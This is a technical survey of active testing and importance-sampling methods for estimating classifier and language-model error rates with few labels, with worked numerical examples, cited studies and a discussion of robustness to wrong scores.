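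The thesis also extends the method to labels with different costs. If labelling input i costs λ_i, the evaluator divides its selection chance by √λ_i, so an email that costs four times as much to label has half the chance it would otherwise have. In a simulation with costs proportional to file size, with a budget that would pay for 100 emails of average size, the method gave estimates as accurate as simple random sampling with eight times that budget. File size was almost uncorrelated with the uncertainty of the label. When Sawade reassigned the costs so that the most informative emails were the most expensive, the advantage over random sampling disappeared.

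### Precision, recall and F-measures

For a spam filter or a medical test, accuracy can be misleading because one class is rare. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really belong to the class of interest, and *recall* is the share of that class that the model flags. With TP for true positives, FP for false alarms and FN for missed cases, both are special cases of the *F-measure*

F = TP / ( η(TP + FP) + (1 − η)(TP + FN) ).

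Setting η = 1 gives precision, η = 0 gives recall, and η = ½ gives their harmonic mean, commonly called F1.

The evaluator can count the flagged inputs in the pool without any labels, so precision is accuracy on a smaller pool. Recall is harder to estimate because the evaluator doesn't know how many members of the class there are and has to estimate both the numerator and the denominator. The self-normalised estimator suits this case. It applies the same selection weights to each sampled input's contribution to the numerator and the denominator.

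*Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) derives the best selection chances for these measures. In the table, e is the probability that the model is wrong on an input, and F is the value of the measure.

| Measure | Flagged inputs | Inputs not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | √( (1 − e)(1 − F)² + eF² ) | 0 |
| Recall | (1 − F) √(1 − e) | F √e |
| General F-measure | √( (1 − e)(1 − F)² + η²eF² ) | (1 − η) F √e |

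Correctly unflagged inputs don't affect recall, so the evaluator wants unflagged inputs that may be missed cases. Suppose recall is about 90%. An unflagged email with a 4% chance of being spam gets a score of 0.9 × √0.04, or 0.18. A flagged email with a 96% chance of being spam gets 0.1 × √0.96, or 0.098. The unflagged email should be almost twice as likely to be selected, even though it is probably not spam.

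The method saved more labels for precision, recall and F1 than for accuracy. In the thesis, Sawade estimated these measures for a spam filter with 69% precision and 98% recall. To match the estimation error from labeling 800 randomly chosen emails, the method needed fewer than 150 labels for recall, fewer than 180 for F1 and fewer than 100 for precision. It needed about 300 for the filter's error rate.

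An evaluator may want to use one sample to estimate several measures. Sawade tested this by choosing inputs with the formula for accuracy and then estimating F1 from them. When the classes were balanced, this worked about as well as choosing inputs with the F1 formula. When one class was rare, the F1 formula was better, both for emails with different proportions of spam and for news articles on ten topics that each made up between 1.2% and 51% of the collection.

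### Comparison with strata

With 200 labels from the example pool, Neyman allocation has a standard error of 1.61 points, compared with 1.70 for the square-root rule. Most of the difference arises because the number of inputs from each group varies between importance samples, as it does between simple random samples.

The variance of a single draw under the square-root rule is 0.0577, of which 0.0531 comes from outcomes varying within the groups and 0.0046 from the changing mix of groups. If the evaluator fixed the number of cases from each group in advance at its average, the second part would disappear and the standard error would be 1.63 points. The rest of the difference comes from changing to the Neyman quotas.

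Those quotas are based on √(e(1 − e)) instead of √e, and the two rules differ most for inputs the model almost certainly gets wrong. If the model failed on every input in a stratum, a couple of labels would be enough to establish that stratum's error rate. With independent draws, the evaluator learns about those errors only by drawing them, so the √e rule gives such inputs the highest chance of selection.

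With the systematic method, an evaluator can get most of the benefit of strata by ordering the inputs by confidence instead of at random. The number selected from each confidence range then differs from its average by at most one. Each input's chance of selection doesn't change, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate remains unbiased, but its standard error becomes harder to estimate.

The example favours strata because all the inputs in a group have the same error probability. With real scores, a wide stratum mixes easier and harder inputs, and only importance sampling can give them different chances of selection. In Sawade's experiments, importance sampling beat a stratified method that updated its quotas as labels arrived. The stratified method did better than random sampling on the spam data once it had enough labels, but barely better on the handwritten digits. Sawade suggests that the cause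 may be poor estimates of the standard deviations or a poor choice of the number of strata.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined the two techniques by using proportional allocation across the strata and importance sampling inside each one. Within each stratum, an input's chance of selection was proportional to a power of a score such as the model's uncertainty. The table shows some of their relative efficiencies.

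| Dataset | Labels | Importance sampling | Combined method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit defaults | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Handwritten digits | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The combination helped most where importance sampling alone gained nothing. On the digits it lost part of importance sampling's gain, probably because quotas proportional to stratum size prevent the evaluator from moving labels towards the riskier strata. In the example, if the evaluator uses the three confidence groups as strata, all the inputs in a stratum have the same score, so the combined method reduces to proportional allocation, with a standard error of 1.87 points instead of 1.70. The combination therefore works best when the strata and the selection chances come from different side information. This was the case for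 the breast cancer data, where Marsigli and Lopez de Haro formed the strata from a tumour measurement and set the chances from the classifier's scores.

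## Choosing tests one at a time as labels arrive

An evaluator who fixes every input's chance of selection in advance can't make use of what the labels reveal. If the first 50 labels show that a model often fails on blurred scans, the other 150 draws still use the old chances. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes this as the main limitation of ordinary importance sampling, because an evaluator who starts with poor chances is stuck with them. Methods such as TS-Neyman adapt the quotas of whole groups. *Active testing* adapts the chances of individual inputs. The procedure comes from Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*:

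1. Train a surrogate model to predict the correct answers, for example on the target model's training data.
2. Use the surrogate to predict the target's loss on every unlabelled input, and turn the predictions into chances of selection.
3. Draw one input at random with those chances and label it.
4. Record the outcome and the chance that the input had of being drawn.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label included, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

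### Weights for changing chances

The evaluator never draws the same input twice, and each input's chance of being drawn changes after every label, so neither of the earlier estimators works. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator requires the overall chance that an input ends up in the sample. That chance is practically impossible to calculate here because it depends on how the surrogate would have changed after labels the evaluator never saw.

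The Hansen–Hurwitz weight, 1/(Nq), depends only on q, the input's chance of being picked at that draw, which the evaluator knows. But the weight is correct only if every input is still available. When labelled inputs are removed from the pool, later draws can't find the errors among them, so the estimate is too low on average. In the pool of 10,000, the evaluator finds about 50 errors with a square-root sample of 200. At a typical draw, about 25 of them have already been found, so the estimated error rate is about 0.25 percentage points too low. In a pool of 1,000 with the same three groups, it would be more than two points too low.

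Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solved this problem for choosing training data, and Kossen and colleagues applied the solution to testing. Before draw m, the evaluator already knows the outcomes of m − 1 inputs and has to estimate only the number of errors among the rest. Let z_m be the outcome of draw m and q_m the chance that the draw had of picking that input. Then

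a_m = (1/N) × (errors found before draw m + z_m / q_m)

is an estimate of the pool's error rate. The average of z_m / q_m is the number of errors still unlabelled, because the chances cancel as before. Each a_m is therefore correct on average, whatever the evaluator drew earlier.

A plain average of the n values of a_m is also unbiased, but it gives too much weight to early labels, since an error found at the first draw also counts in every later a_m. With a pool of four, two labels and equal chances throughout, the first outcome would get a weight of 1.25 and the second 0.75, for no good reason. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) corrects this by giving a_m a share of the average proportional to 1 / ((N − m)(N − m + 1)), so later steps count for more. Collecting the terms for each outcome gives

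p̂ = (1/n) Σ v_m z_m, where

v_m = 1 + ((N − n) / (N − m)) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1).

Just before draw m, N − m + 1 inputs are still unlabelled. If they all have the same chance of selection, (N − m + 1) q_m equals 1 and so does the weight. The weight is below 1 for an input with a higher chance and above 1 for an input with a lower chance. When all N inputs have been labelled (n = N), every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE is unbiased if every unlabelled input has some chance of selection at every draw.

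### Two labels from a pool of four

Suppose the pool holds four inputs and the evaluator can label two. The target model is wrong on A and D, so the true error rate is 50%. The surrogate predicts the error on A but not the one on D. With N = 4 and n = 2, the formula for the first weight is

v_1 = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4q_1) − 1).

| Input | Target's answer | Chance of being drawn first | Weight if drawn first |
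| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Wrong | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | Right | 1/4 | 1 |
| C | Right | 1/8 | 5/3 |
| D | Wrong | 1/8 | 5/3 |

The evaluator draws A and finds that the target is wrong. B resembles A, so the retrained surrogate gives B a chance of 1/2 at the second draw and leaves 1/4 each for C and D. The second weight simplifies to 1/(3q_2), which is 2/3 for B and 4/3 for C or D. The three possible estimates are

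- A then B: (2/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0) / 2 = 1/3
- A then C: (2/3 × 1 + 4/3 × 0) / 2 = 1/3
- A then D: (2/3 × 1 + 4/3 × 1) / 2 = 1.

Weighting these by their chances gives 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1, or 1/2.

The same calculation gives an average estimate of 1/3 if the evaluator draws B or C first, and 1 if they draw D first. Over all the possible first draws, the average is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 1/3 + 1/8 × 1 = 1/2,

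which is the true error rate. The surrogate was wrong to suspect B, but that doesn't matter for the average, because the second chance cancels against the second weight. With the Hansen–Hurwitz weights, the average estimate would have been 42%.

### The expected loss

LURE works with any chances above zero, but its precision depends on choosing good ones. Kossen and colleagues select inputs in proportion to the loss that the surrogate expects:

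q(x) ∝ Σ π(y) × L(f(x), y),

where π(y) is the surrogate's probability that y is the correct answer, f(x) is the target's answer, L is the loss, and the sum runs over the possible answers. For accuracy, this is 1 minus the surrogate's probability for the target's answer. If the target classifies a growth as benign and the surrogate gives that a probability of 70%, the score is 0.3.

If the evaluator uses the target as its own surrogate, the score depends only on the target's confidence, so the method rarely selects confident errors. A separate surrogate can help even if it is no more accurate than the target.

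The score differs from those used in active learning because of *irreducible noise*, meaning uncertainty that more data can't remove. Suppose specialists split evenly over whether a certain kind of scan shows a tumour. A learner gains little from labelling many such scans, since the next label will be as unpredictable as the last. But a model will be wrong on about half of them, and an evaluator has to count those errors. Popular active-learning scores such as mutual information are high when further training could reduce the uncertainty and low when the uncertainty is only noise. When Kossen and colleagues used mutual information to choose test images of clothing, it did worse than the target model's predictive entropy, which includes both kinds of uncertainty.

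For right-or-wrong outcomes, the expected loss is the error probability e, so the square-root rule would be better with a well-calibrated surrogate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues attribute the root-mean-square version of that rule to Kossen and colleagues, whose 2021 paper actually uses the plain expected loss.

### Results on image classifiers

Kossen and colleagues began with a small artificial problem. They fitted a curve to five points, used another 45 as the test pool, and retrained the surrogate after every label. Across 5,000 repetitions, estimates from five actively chosen labels had as small a standard deviation as estimates from 40 random ones.

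They then trained classifiers on only 250 images and labelled up to 1,000 test images from a pool of 5,000. For a standard network that classified clothing, choosing tests by the network's own entropy worked worse than simple random sampling. Choosing them with a second network of the same kind, retrained as labels arrived, worked better than random sampling. An ensemble of networks trained once, without any test labels, did better still, and a random forest, a much simpler type of model, did best.

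In Kossen and colleagues' largest experiments, the target models were trained on 50,000 images and the pool had 1,000 test images. They used ensembles of 5 to 10 networks as surrogates and never updated them. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as simple random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The reduction was similar when they estimated accuracy instead of a continuous loss.

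Those savings are based on median squared errors, which can make a method look better than it is if it occasionally produces a very large error. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 inputs from the pool of 10,000 in proportion to their true error probabilities. This gives the same mean squared error as simple random sampling, but less than half the median squared error. In 88% of samples, the evaluator finds none of the confident group's errors and the estimate tends to be slightly too low. In the other 12%, each such error adds 11.4 points to the estimate. Kossen and colleagues reached the same conclusions using the average logarithm of the squared error, but that measure also gives less weight to rare large errors.

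They did cap the weights at about 5, by keeping every input's chance of being selected to at least 0.2 times its chance under equal selection. In the example, this cap would only reduce the jump from 11.4 points to about 10.

Retraining the surrogate doesn't correct the weights of inputs that the evaluator has already drawn. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Active Surrogate Estimators* that weights from a poor early surrogate stay in the estimate and can greatly increase its variance. They propose estimating the loss from the surrogate's predictions alone, which gives up the guarantee of unbiasedness.

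### Cheaper surrogates for language models

For a large language model, the full procedure is very expensive. The evaluator would have to retrain a surrogate repeatedly, run it on the whole pool after each update, and run the target on the whole pool as well. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, cut all three costs:

- They replace retraining with *in-context learning*. The evaluator labels a few random inputs, puts them in the surrogate's prompt as examples, and never updates the surrogate again.
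- The surrogate can be smaller than the target, and has to process each input in the pool only once.
- The evaluator can use the surrogate's predictions in place of the target's when computing the scores. The target then has to answer only the n selected inputs instead of all N.

The experiments covered four text-classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), sentiment in financial news, hate speech, and whether a sentence is subjective. Each pool held 2,200 to 10,000 texts. The target models were the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (2023), with and without examples in the prompt. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the target model gave to the correct label, so a confident error raised the loss much more than a hesitant one.

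The estimation error was a median of 32% lower than with simple random sampling, across the tasks, targets, surrogates and label budgets from 1 to 400. This corresponds to a relative efficiency of about 1.5. The 7B surrogate worked well even for the 70B target, including when Berrada and colleagues did not use the target's predictions on the pool. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from another company, also worked well for the 70B target. Like the 2021 results, these are medians over repeated runs, so occasional large errors would barely affect them.

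The gains were less reliable on MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Active testing still beat random sampling in most settings, but not when the target was the 70B model with examples in its prompt. Gemma was a particularly good surrogate for the Llama models, probably because models from different families make different mistakes.

Berrada and colleagues also tried the method on questions that already had labels, where the aim is to run the target model on only some of them. They scored each question by the surrogate's loss on its known label. This beat random selection on three of the four classification tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth, financial news.

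### Wrong labels in SST-2

Active testing clearly failed in one case, estimating the loss poorly when the 70B model was both the surrogate and the target on SST-2. For 45 texts, the model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%, and Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of those labels were wrong. Of the 136 labels with a probability below 5%, 67% were wrong. Removing the 45 texts from the pool reduced the problem, and removing all 136 eliminated it.

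A strong surrogate makes this problem worse. When it agrees with the target that a review is positive, the review gets a low chance of selection and therefore a high weight. If the recorded label is wrongly "negative", the evaluator multiplies a large loss by a large weight. The 7B surrogate worked well on the same task, presumably because its less certain predictions gave these reviews a higher chance of selection.

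Wrong labels bias active testing and simple random sampling by the same amount on average, because both methods give unbiased estimates of the loss measured against the recorded labels. But wrong labels add more variance under active testing. In the pool of 10,000, a correct answer that an annotator wrongly marks as an error adds 0.5 points to the estimate from a simple random sample of 200. The same mistake in the confident group adds 0.94 points under the square-root rule and 2.85 points when selection is proportional to e.

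Removing inputs with high losses is a poor solution in a real evaluation. About 45 of the 136 texts were correctly labelled, so the model was wrong about them, and leaving them out makes it look better than it is. It is safer to have a second expert check the labels with large weights. The expert should check cases where the model appears right as well as those where it appears wrong, because checking only the apparent errors can raise the model's score but never lower it.

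### Questions with changing options

These classification tasks have the same possible labels for every input. In question answering, the options differ between questions, and a model may write a long answer instead of choosing a label. Liu and colleagues got no gain from LURE when the model generated its answers.

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) try to make uncertainty comparable across questions by turning each one into a true-or-false statement. GPT-4o combines the question with the target's second most probable answer, and the target judges whether the statement is true. Among answers with at least 70% confidence, this separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. The AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71 on biomedical research questions, from 0.69 to 0.72 on medical exams and from 0.77 to 0.79 on school science.

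The best selection score reduced the estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling, averaged over the three datasets. Selecting by the model's plain entropy nearly doubled the error. The evidence for the improvement is weak because the score was the best of nine and each figure is an average of only ten runs. With ten runs, chance alone can easily change a mean squared error by 40%.

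The reason the score worked is also unclear. If p is the probability that the model gives to "true", the score is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say the formula gives less weight to answers on which the model is deceptively confident. But it gives 0.69 when p is 50% and 1.20 when p is 90%, so selecting in proportion to it favours confident answers. This might help find confident errors, but it contradicts the reason they give.

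The method also seems to estimate accuracy on the true-or-false statements, which can differ from accuracy on the original questions. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77% on the statements and 74% on the original questions in biomedicine, 64% and 59% on the medical exams, and 74% and 80% on school science. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the study doesn't show whether the approach would work for free-text answers.

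One variant picked a cluster of similar questions at random, then a question within the cluster by entropy. A question's chance of selection was the product of these two probabilities, which was so small for some questions that their weights became huge. On the biomedical questions, the error was 57% higher than with random sampling. Ignoring the weights reduced the error by 69% but made the estimate biased.

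### When updating is worth the cost

For large models, the best-supported reductions in labeling don't depend on updating the surrogate. Kossen and colleagues used fixed ensembles in their largest experiments, and Berrada and colleagues fixed the surrogate after the first few examples. Once the surrogate is fixed, the scores don't change, so the evaluator can draw the rest of the sample at once and send it to the experts in one batch. LURE is still the right estimator, because each draw removes an input from the pool and so changes the other inputs' chances of being drawn next.

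Updating can't help much if the initial scores are already good. In the pool of 10,000, the standard error was 1.77 points with the overconfident model's scores and 1.70 with the square-root rule and the true error rates. Knowing the true rates therefore reduced the variance by only 8%, and a method that had to learn them during the test would reduce it by less.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on updating a prediction model as labels arrive. Its method draws inputs one at a time from the unlabelled pool, updates a simple prediction model after every label, and uses the predictions to correct the estimate. Two of the datasets concern language-model accuracy on pools of about 10,000 questions, and the others cover subjects such as personal income, malware and drug screening. On most of the seven datasets compared, its estimates were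 more precise than those of an older method that goes through the inputs in a fixed order and decides whether to label each one. But on two of them, drug screening and a survey about online scams, its estimates were less precise than those from simple random sampling at every labelling budget.

To isolate the effect of updating, Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on six datasets with the prediction model frozen. Freezing made the estimates less precise for the income data and both sets of language-model questions, and more precise for malware, drug screening and the scam survey. On the language-model questions, the prediction model started from the average of earlier models, so it had a lot to learn about the model under test. On the three datasets where updates hurt, even the first update made the predictions worse on average. Wu and colleagues could check whether updates improved the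 predictions only because they had all the labels. An evaluator would have to judge this from a pilot sample or other labelled data.

Updating after every label is also slow and takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 inputs and 200 labels, the evaluator has to compute almost two million scores instead of 10,000, and retrain the surrogate up to 199 times. If experts take a day to return each label, the test lasts more than six months.

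Updating in batches avoids most of this burden. In *Active Measurement*, Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) improve their prediction model and refine an unbiased estimate after each new set of labels. LURE also allows batching, because the selection probabilities at each draw may depend on some or all of the earlier labels. An evaluator could send out four batches of 50 cases for labeling and retrain the surrogate only three times. Kossen and colleagues retrained theirs 12 times over 1,000 labels in their experiments with small training sets, mostly near the start.

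## When the side information is wrong

Sampling with unequal probabilities gives an unbiased estimate even when the scores used to set those probabilities are wrong. But an estimate can be correct on average and still be slightly too low in most samples and far too high in a few.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example believes that the model errs on one confident input in 10,000, when it really errs on one in 50. The square-root rule then assigns, on average, only 8 of the 200 draws to the confident group, 103 to the middle group and 89 to the unsure group. Each draw from the confident group represents about 870 inputs, so a single error among these draws adds 8.7 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

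| Confident errors drawn | Share of samples | Average estimate (true rate 11.4%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 10.0% |
| One | 14% | 18.7% |
| Two or more | 1% | 27% or more |

The standard error is 3.60 points, compared with 2.25 for simple random sampling, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 78 random ones. The evaluator would probably not notice, because 85% of samples contain no confident error, and in those the standard error calculated from the sample is about 0.98 points. That is close to the 1.01 points expected if the belief were true, so the design would appear to be working.

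Strata don't help if the evaluator uses the same believed error rates to set the quotas. Neyman allocation would then give the three groups 10, 118 and 72 labels, with a standard error of 3.24 points. Proportional allocation doesn't use those rates, so its standard error stays at 1.87 points.

The damage depends on how far the belief is from the truth. The table shows the square-root rule with different beliefs about the confident group and correct beliefs about the other two.

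| Believed error rate | Confident draws | Points added by one confident error | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 161 | 0.4 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 130 | 0.5 | 2.03 |
| 2% (correct) | 74 | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| 0.2% | 32 | 2.2 | 2.03 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 8.7 | 3.60 |
| 0.0001% | 0.8 | 84 | 10.9 |

Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten does the same harm as underestimating it by a factor of ten. But an error rate can't exceed 100%, so the harm from overestimating is at most 2.68 points here, while the harm from underestimating has no such limit.

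### Basu's elephants

The best-known warning about this problem is a story from survey statistics. *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971) describes a circus owner who wants a rough estimate of the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Three years ago an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer thinks this is still true. The owner therefore plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

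The circus statistician objects that this estimate is biased. They compromise by giving Sambo a 99 in 100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a 1 in 4,900 chance. They draw Sambo, and the owner is ready to multiply his weight by 50. The statistician tells him that the proper Horvitz–Thompson estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

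The estimate is unbiased. If every elephant weighed four tonnes, the true total would be 200 tonnes. The estimate would be 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01, so its expected value would be 200 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) includes a plot in which the unbiased estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample, while the owner's estimate is close to it.

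Both examples go wrong because the chances of selection are far from proportional to the quantities being added up. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is precise when the two are roughly proportional. Sambo was about as heavy as the other elephants but had 4,851 times their chance of selection. In the pool of 10,000, the evaluator makes the unsure inputs 77 times as likely to be selected as the confident ones, although the ratio should be 5.5 given the true error rates.

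### The statisticians' replies

Jaroslav Hájek answered Basu by changing the estimator. As Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount, he proposed using a known quantity a, such as each elephant's old weight, to form a ratio:

estimated total = (total of all a) × (Σ y_i / π_i) / (Σ a_i / π_i),

where y is the new weight, π is the chance of selection, and the last two sums run over the sample. With only one elephant in the sample, π cancels. If the herd used to weigh 200 tonnes and Jumbo has grown from 6 tonnes to 6.3, the estimate is 210 tonnes. If the draw picks Sambo, the estimate is 50 times Sambo's weight, as the owner wanted.

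Setting every a to 1 gives the self-normalised estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. In the example, this would raise the evaluator's error from 3.60 points to more than 4, because the sum of the weights depends heavily on the number of confident inputs drawn, which averages about eight. If the model made no errors on the confident inputs drawn, a sample with four of them would give an estimated error rate of about 16%, and a sample with twelve would give about 7%.

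Hájek's remedy suits elephants because they all have similar weights. Datta and Polson list similar values as one of three situations that favor his estimator. The other two are a sample size that varies by chance, and large values that tend to have small chances of selection. Errors in a model test, however, are rare, and the evaluator tries to give them large chances of selection. In Datta and Polson's simulations, where the chances of selection were unrelated to the outcomes, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had 4.3 times the mean squared error of Hájek's when 60% to 90% of outcomes were 1, but only 1.6 times when 10% to 40% were.

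A Bayesian estimator that ignores the weights did best in those simulations. But it became biased upwards when Datta and Polson made outcomes of 1 more common among cases with a higher chance of selection, as happens when an evaluator oversamples likely errors.

Other statisticians questioned whether estimates should be based on random selection. In 1970 Richard Royall argued for using a model of the population both to choose the sample and to draw conclusions from it. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) describes the dispute that followed. Royall's first recommendation typically meant sampling only the largest units, and within three years he withdrew it in favour of samples that resemble the population. In 1983 Morris Hansen and two colleagues showed that a departure from Royall's model could substantially distort the results even when it was too small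 for most tests to detect.

Brewer favours combining the two approaches. A model is most useful when the sample is small, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimator protects against a wrong model as the sample grows. An evaluator can make a similar compromise by using the scores to guide selection but limiting how far they can lower any input's chance of being selected.

### Mixing in uniform sampling

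The simplest limit is to make some of the draws uniformly at random. If s_i is the chance that the scores give to input i, the new chance is

q_i = (1 − ρ) s_i + ρ / N,

where ρ is the uniform share. The statistician Tim Hesterberg called this a *defensive mixture* in 1995. For each draw, the evaluator uses the uniform chances with probability ρ and the scores otherwise. The weight always uses the combined chance q_i, whichever way the input was drawn.

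Because q_i is at least ρ/N, the weight 1/(N q_i) can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, no input counts for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample. In the example, the average number of confident draws rises from 8 to 34, and a confident error adds 2.0 points instead of 8.7.

| Uniform share | Largest possible weight | Standard error, correct belief | Standard error, wrong belief |
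| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | No limit | 1.70 | 3.60 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.70 | 2.35 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.81 | 1.70 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A 20% share raises the standard error by only 0.02 points if the belief is right and lowers it by 1.63 if it is wrong. The 50% share does so well with the wrong belief because the mixture happens to give each group nearly the ideal number of draws. Quotas can be mixed in the same way. Combining proportional quotas with the mistaken Neyman quotas in a 1:4 ratio gives 36, 102 and 62 labels and lowers the standard error from 3.24 points to 1.92.

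The cap doesn't guarantee a better result than simple random sampling. The variance can be as high as

(1/n) (p/ρ − p²),

which for a 20% share is 5.5 times the baseline's. This worst case would require the scores to give every one of the model's errors a chance of practically zero.

Another approach is to draw the sample as before and cap the weights afterwards. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* (Zong, Zhu and Zou, 2019) replaces very small inclusion probabilities with a larger threshold to reduce the mean squared error. In the example, capping the weights at 5 after drawing with the wrong belief gives a typical error of 1.71 points, lower than the 1.97 from mixing. But this error includes a bias of 1.0 point, because the capped weights no longer represent the whole confident group, and more labels don't reduce that bias. The two methods are about equally accurate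 with 400 labels, and mixing is better with more.

### Learning how much to trust the scores

A fixed uniform share ignores any evidence about how good the scores are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the best share from data. Their method decides independently for each input whether to label it, with probability π_i, so the number of labels varies slightly around the budget. It also uses predictions to correct the estimate. The part of the variance that depends on the selection probabilities is proportional to

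Σ d_i / π_i,

where d_i is the expected squared difference between the outcome and its prediction. (For an estimator that uses no predictions, d_i is the error probability.)

The method has three steps:

1. Label a first batch of inputs and use it to fit an estimate d̂_i for every input in the pool.
2. Define a path of sampling rules that runs from the scores at ρ = 0 to uniform sampling at ρ = 1, with the same expected number of labels throughout.
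3. Try many values of ρ and keep the one with the smallest estimated variance.

On the linear path, each rule is a defensive mixture. On the geometric path, the evaluator raises the original probabilities to the power 1 − ρ and rescales them to fit the budget. This makes the probabilities more even but doesn't cap the weights. In the example with the wrong belief, ρ = 0.2 gives a standard error of 2.56 points on the geometric path and 1.97 on the linear one. The geometric path's lowest standard error is 1.72 points, at ρ of about 0.65.

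There is a circularity in step 3. If the evaluator derives both the selection probabilities and d̂ from the same belief, the formula finds those probabilities ideal and always chooses ρ = 0. Li, Zrnic and Candès therefore minimise the variance under the worst errors in d̂ up to some total size c. The worst errors fall mainly on the inputs with the smallest chances of selection, so the quantity to minimise becomes

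Σ d̂_i / π_i + c √( Σ 1 / π_i² ).

The second term penalises small probabilities. A large c makes the rule closer to uniform sampling. The evaluator chooses c by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on labels held out from the fitting.

Li, Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging, on census data about age and income, and on three sets of texts annotated by GPT-4o. On the approval survey, ordinary score-based sampling was less precise than uniform sampling when there was little data to fit the error estimates. The robust version did at least as well as both for all sizes of the first batch, and moved away from uniform sampling as that batch grew. On the texts, sampling in proportion to one minus GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave very imprecise estimates, while the robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative.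 The geometric path did best on the approval survey, and Li, Zrnic and Candès recommend it as the default.

Their guarantee of doing no worse than uniform sampling holds only for large samples, and only if the estimated ρ approaches the best one. Rare errors make the best ρ hard to estimate, just as they make it hard to set quotas from a pilot sample. In the example, about half of all first batches of 50 random labels would contain no confident error, and in those cases the evaluator would depend on the penalty term. The paper also acknowledges that a poor choice of the allowed errors can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

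Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, drop the fixed path. They object that an evaluator can't tune a mixing share in practice because the labels needed to do so are missing. OPAL instead learns a smooth curve that converts an uncertainty score u into a labelling probability:

log(1 / π(u)) = Σ β_b h_b(u).

The h_b are the building blocks of a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and the β_b are the coefficients to learn. The method chooses them to minimise

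Σ d̂_i exp( Σ β_b h_b(u_i) ),

which is the estimated variance again, subject to the label budget and to every probability being at most 1. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima, so standard software can find the best curve. Inputs with similar scores get similar probabilities, so one badly wrong d̂ can't give a single input an extreme weight.

Ma and Candès used OPAL on a large set of chest X-rays to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients over and under 40. With 10% to 20% of the cases labelled, the estimate was as precise as one made without predictions from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. Part of that gain came from using a model's predictions in the estimate, but OPAL also did better than uniform and score-proportional sampling when they used the same predictions.

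Smoothing protects against noisy scores for individual inputs, but it helps less when a model is overconfident about a whole region. In the X-ray example, the estimated variance is f(1 − f), where f is the model's own probability. If f is 0.0001 for 7,000 inputs and the true rate is 0.02, a smooth curve can still give all of them too low a chance of selection.

### Importance sampling inside strata

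Another safeguard is to stop the scores from moving labels between groups. The combined method of Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, known as *stratified importance sampling*, does this with its proportional quotas. If q_i is now the chance of input i at each draw from its own stratum, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_g × (1/n_g) Σ z_i / (N_g q_i),

where the inner sum runs over the n_g draws from stratum g and N_g is the number of inputs in that stratum. Each inner average is an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, so the total is unbiased.

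Marsigli and Lopez de Haro derive conditions under which the combination beats each of its parts. Let T_g be the variance of one draw's term, z_i / (N_g q_i), in stratum g. The combination beats plain proportional allocation if

Σ W_g T_g < Σ W_g p_g(1 − p_g).

The scores can therefore make matters worse in some strata, as long as they help enough in the others.

The comparison with plain importance sampling also depends on r_g, the share of draws that unrestricted importance sampling would send to stratum g. The combination is better if

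Σ W_g (W_g / r_g − 1) T_g + ( Σ W_g² p_g² / r_g − p² ) > 0.

The second part is never negative. It is the variance from the changing mix of strata, which fixed quotas remove. The first part is negative when importance sampling reduces variance by drawing more from the strata with the most variable outcomes, which proportional quotas prevent.

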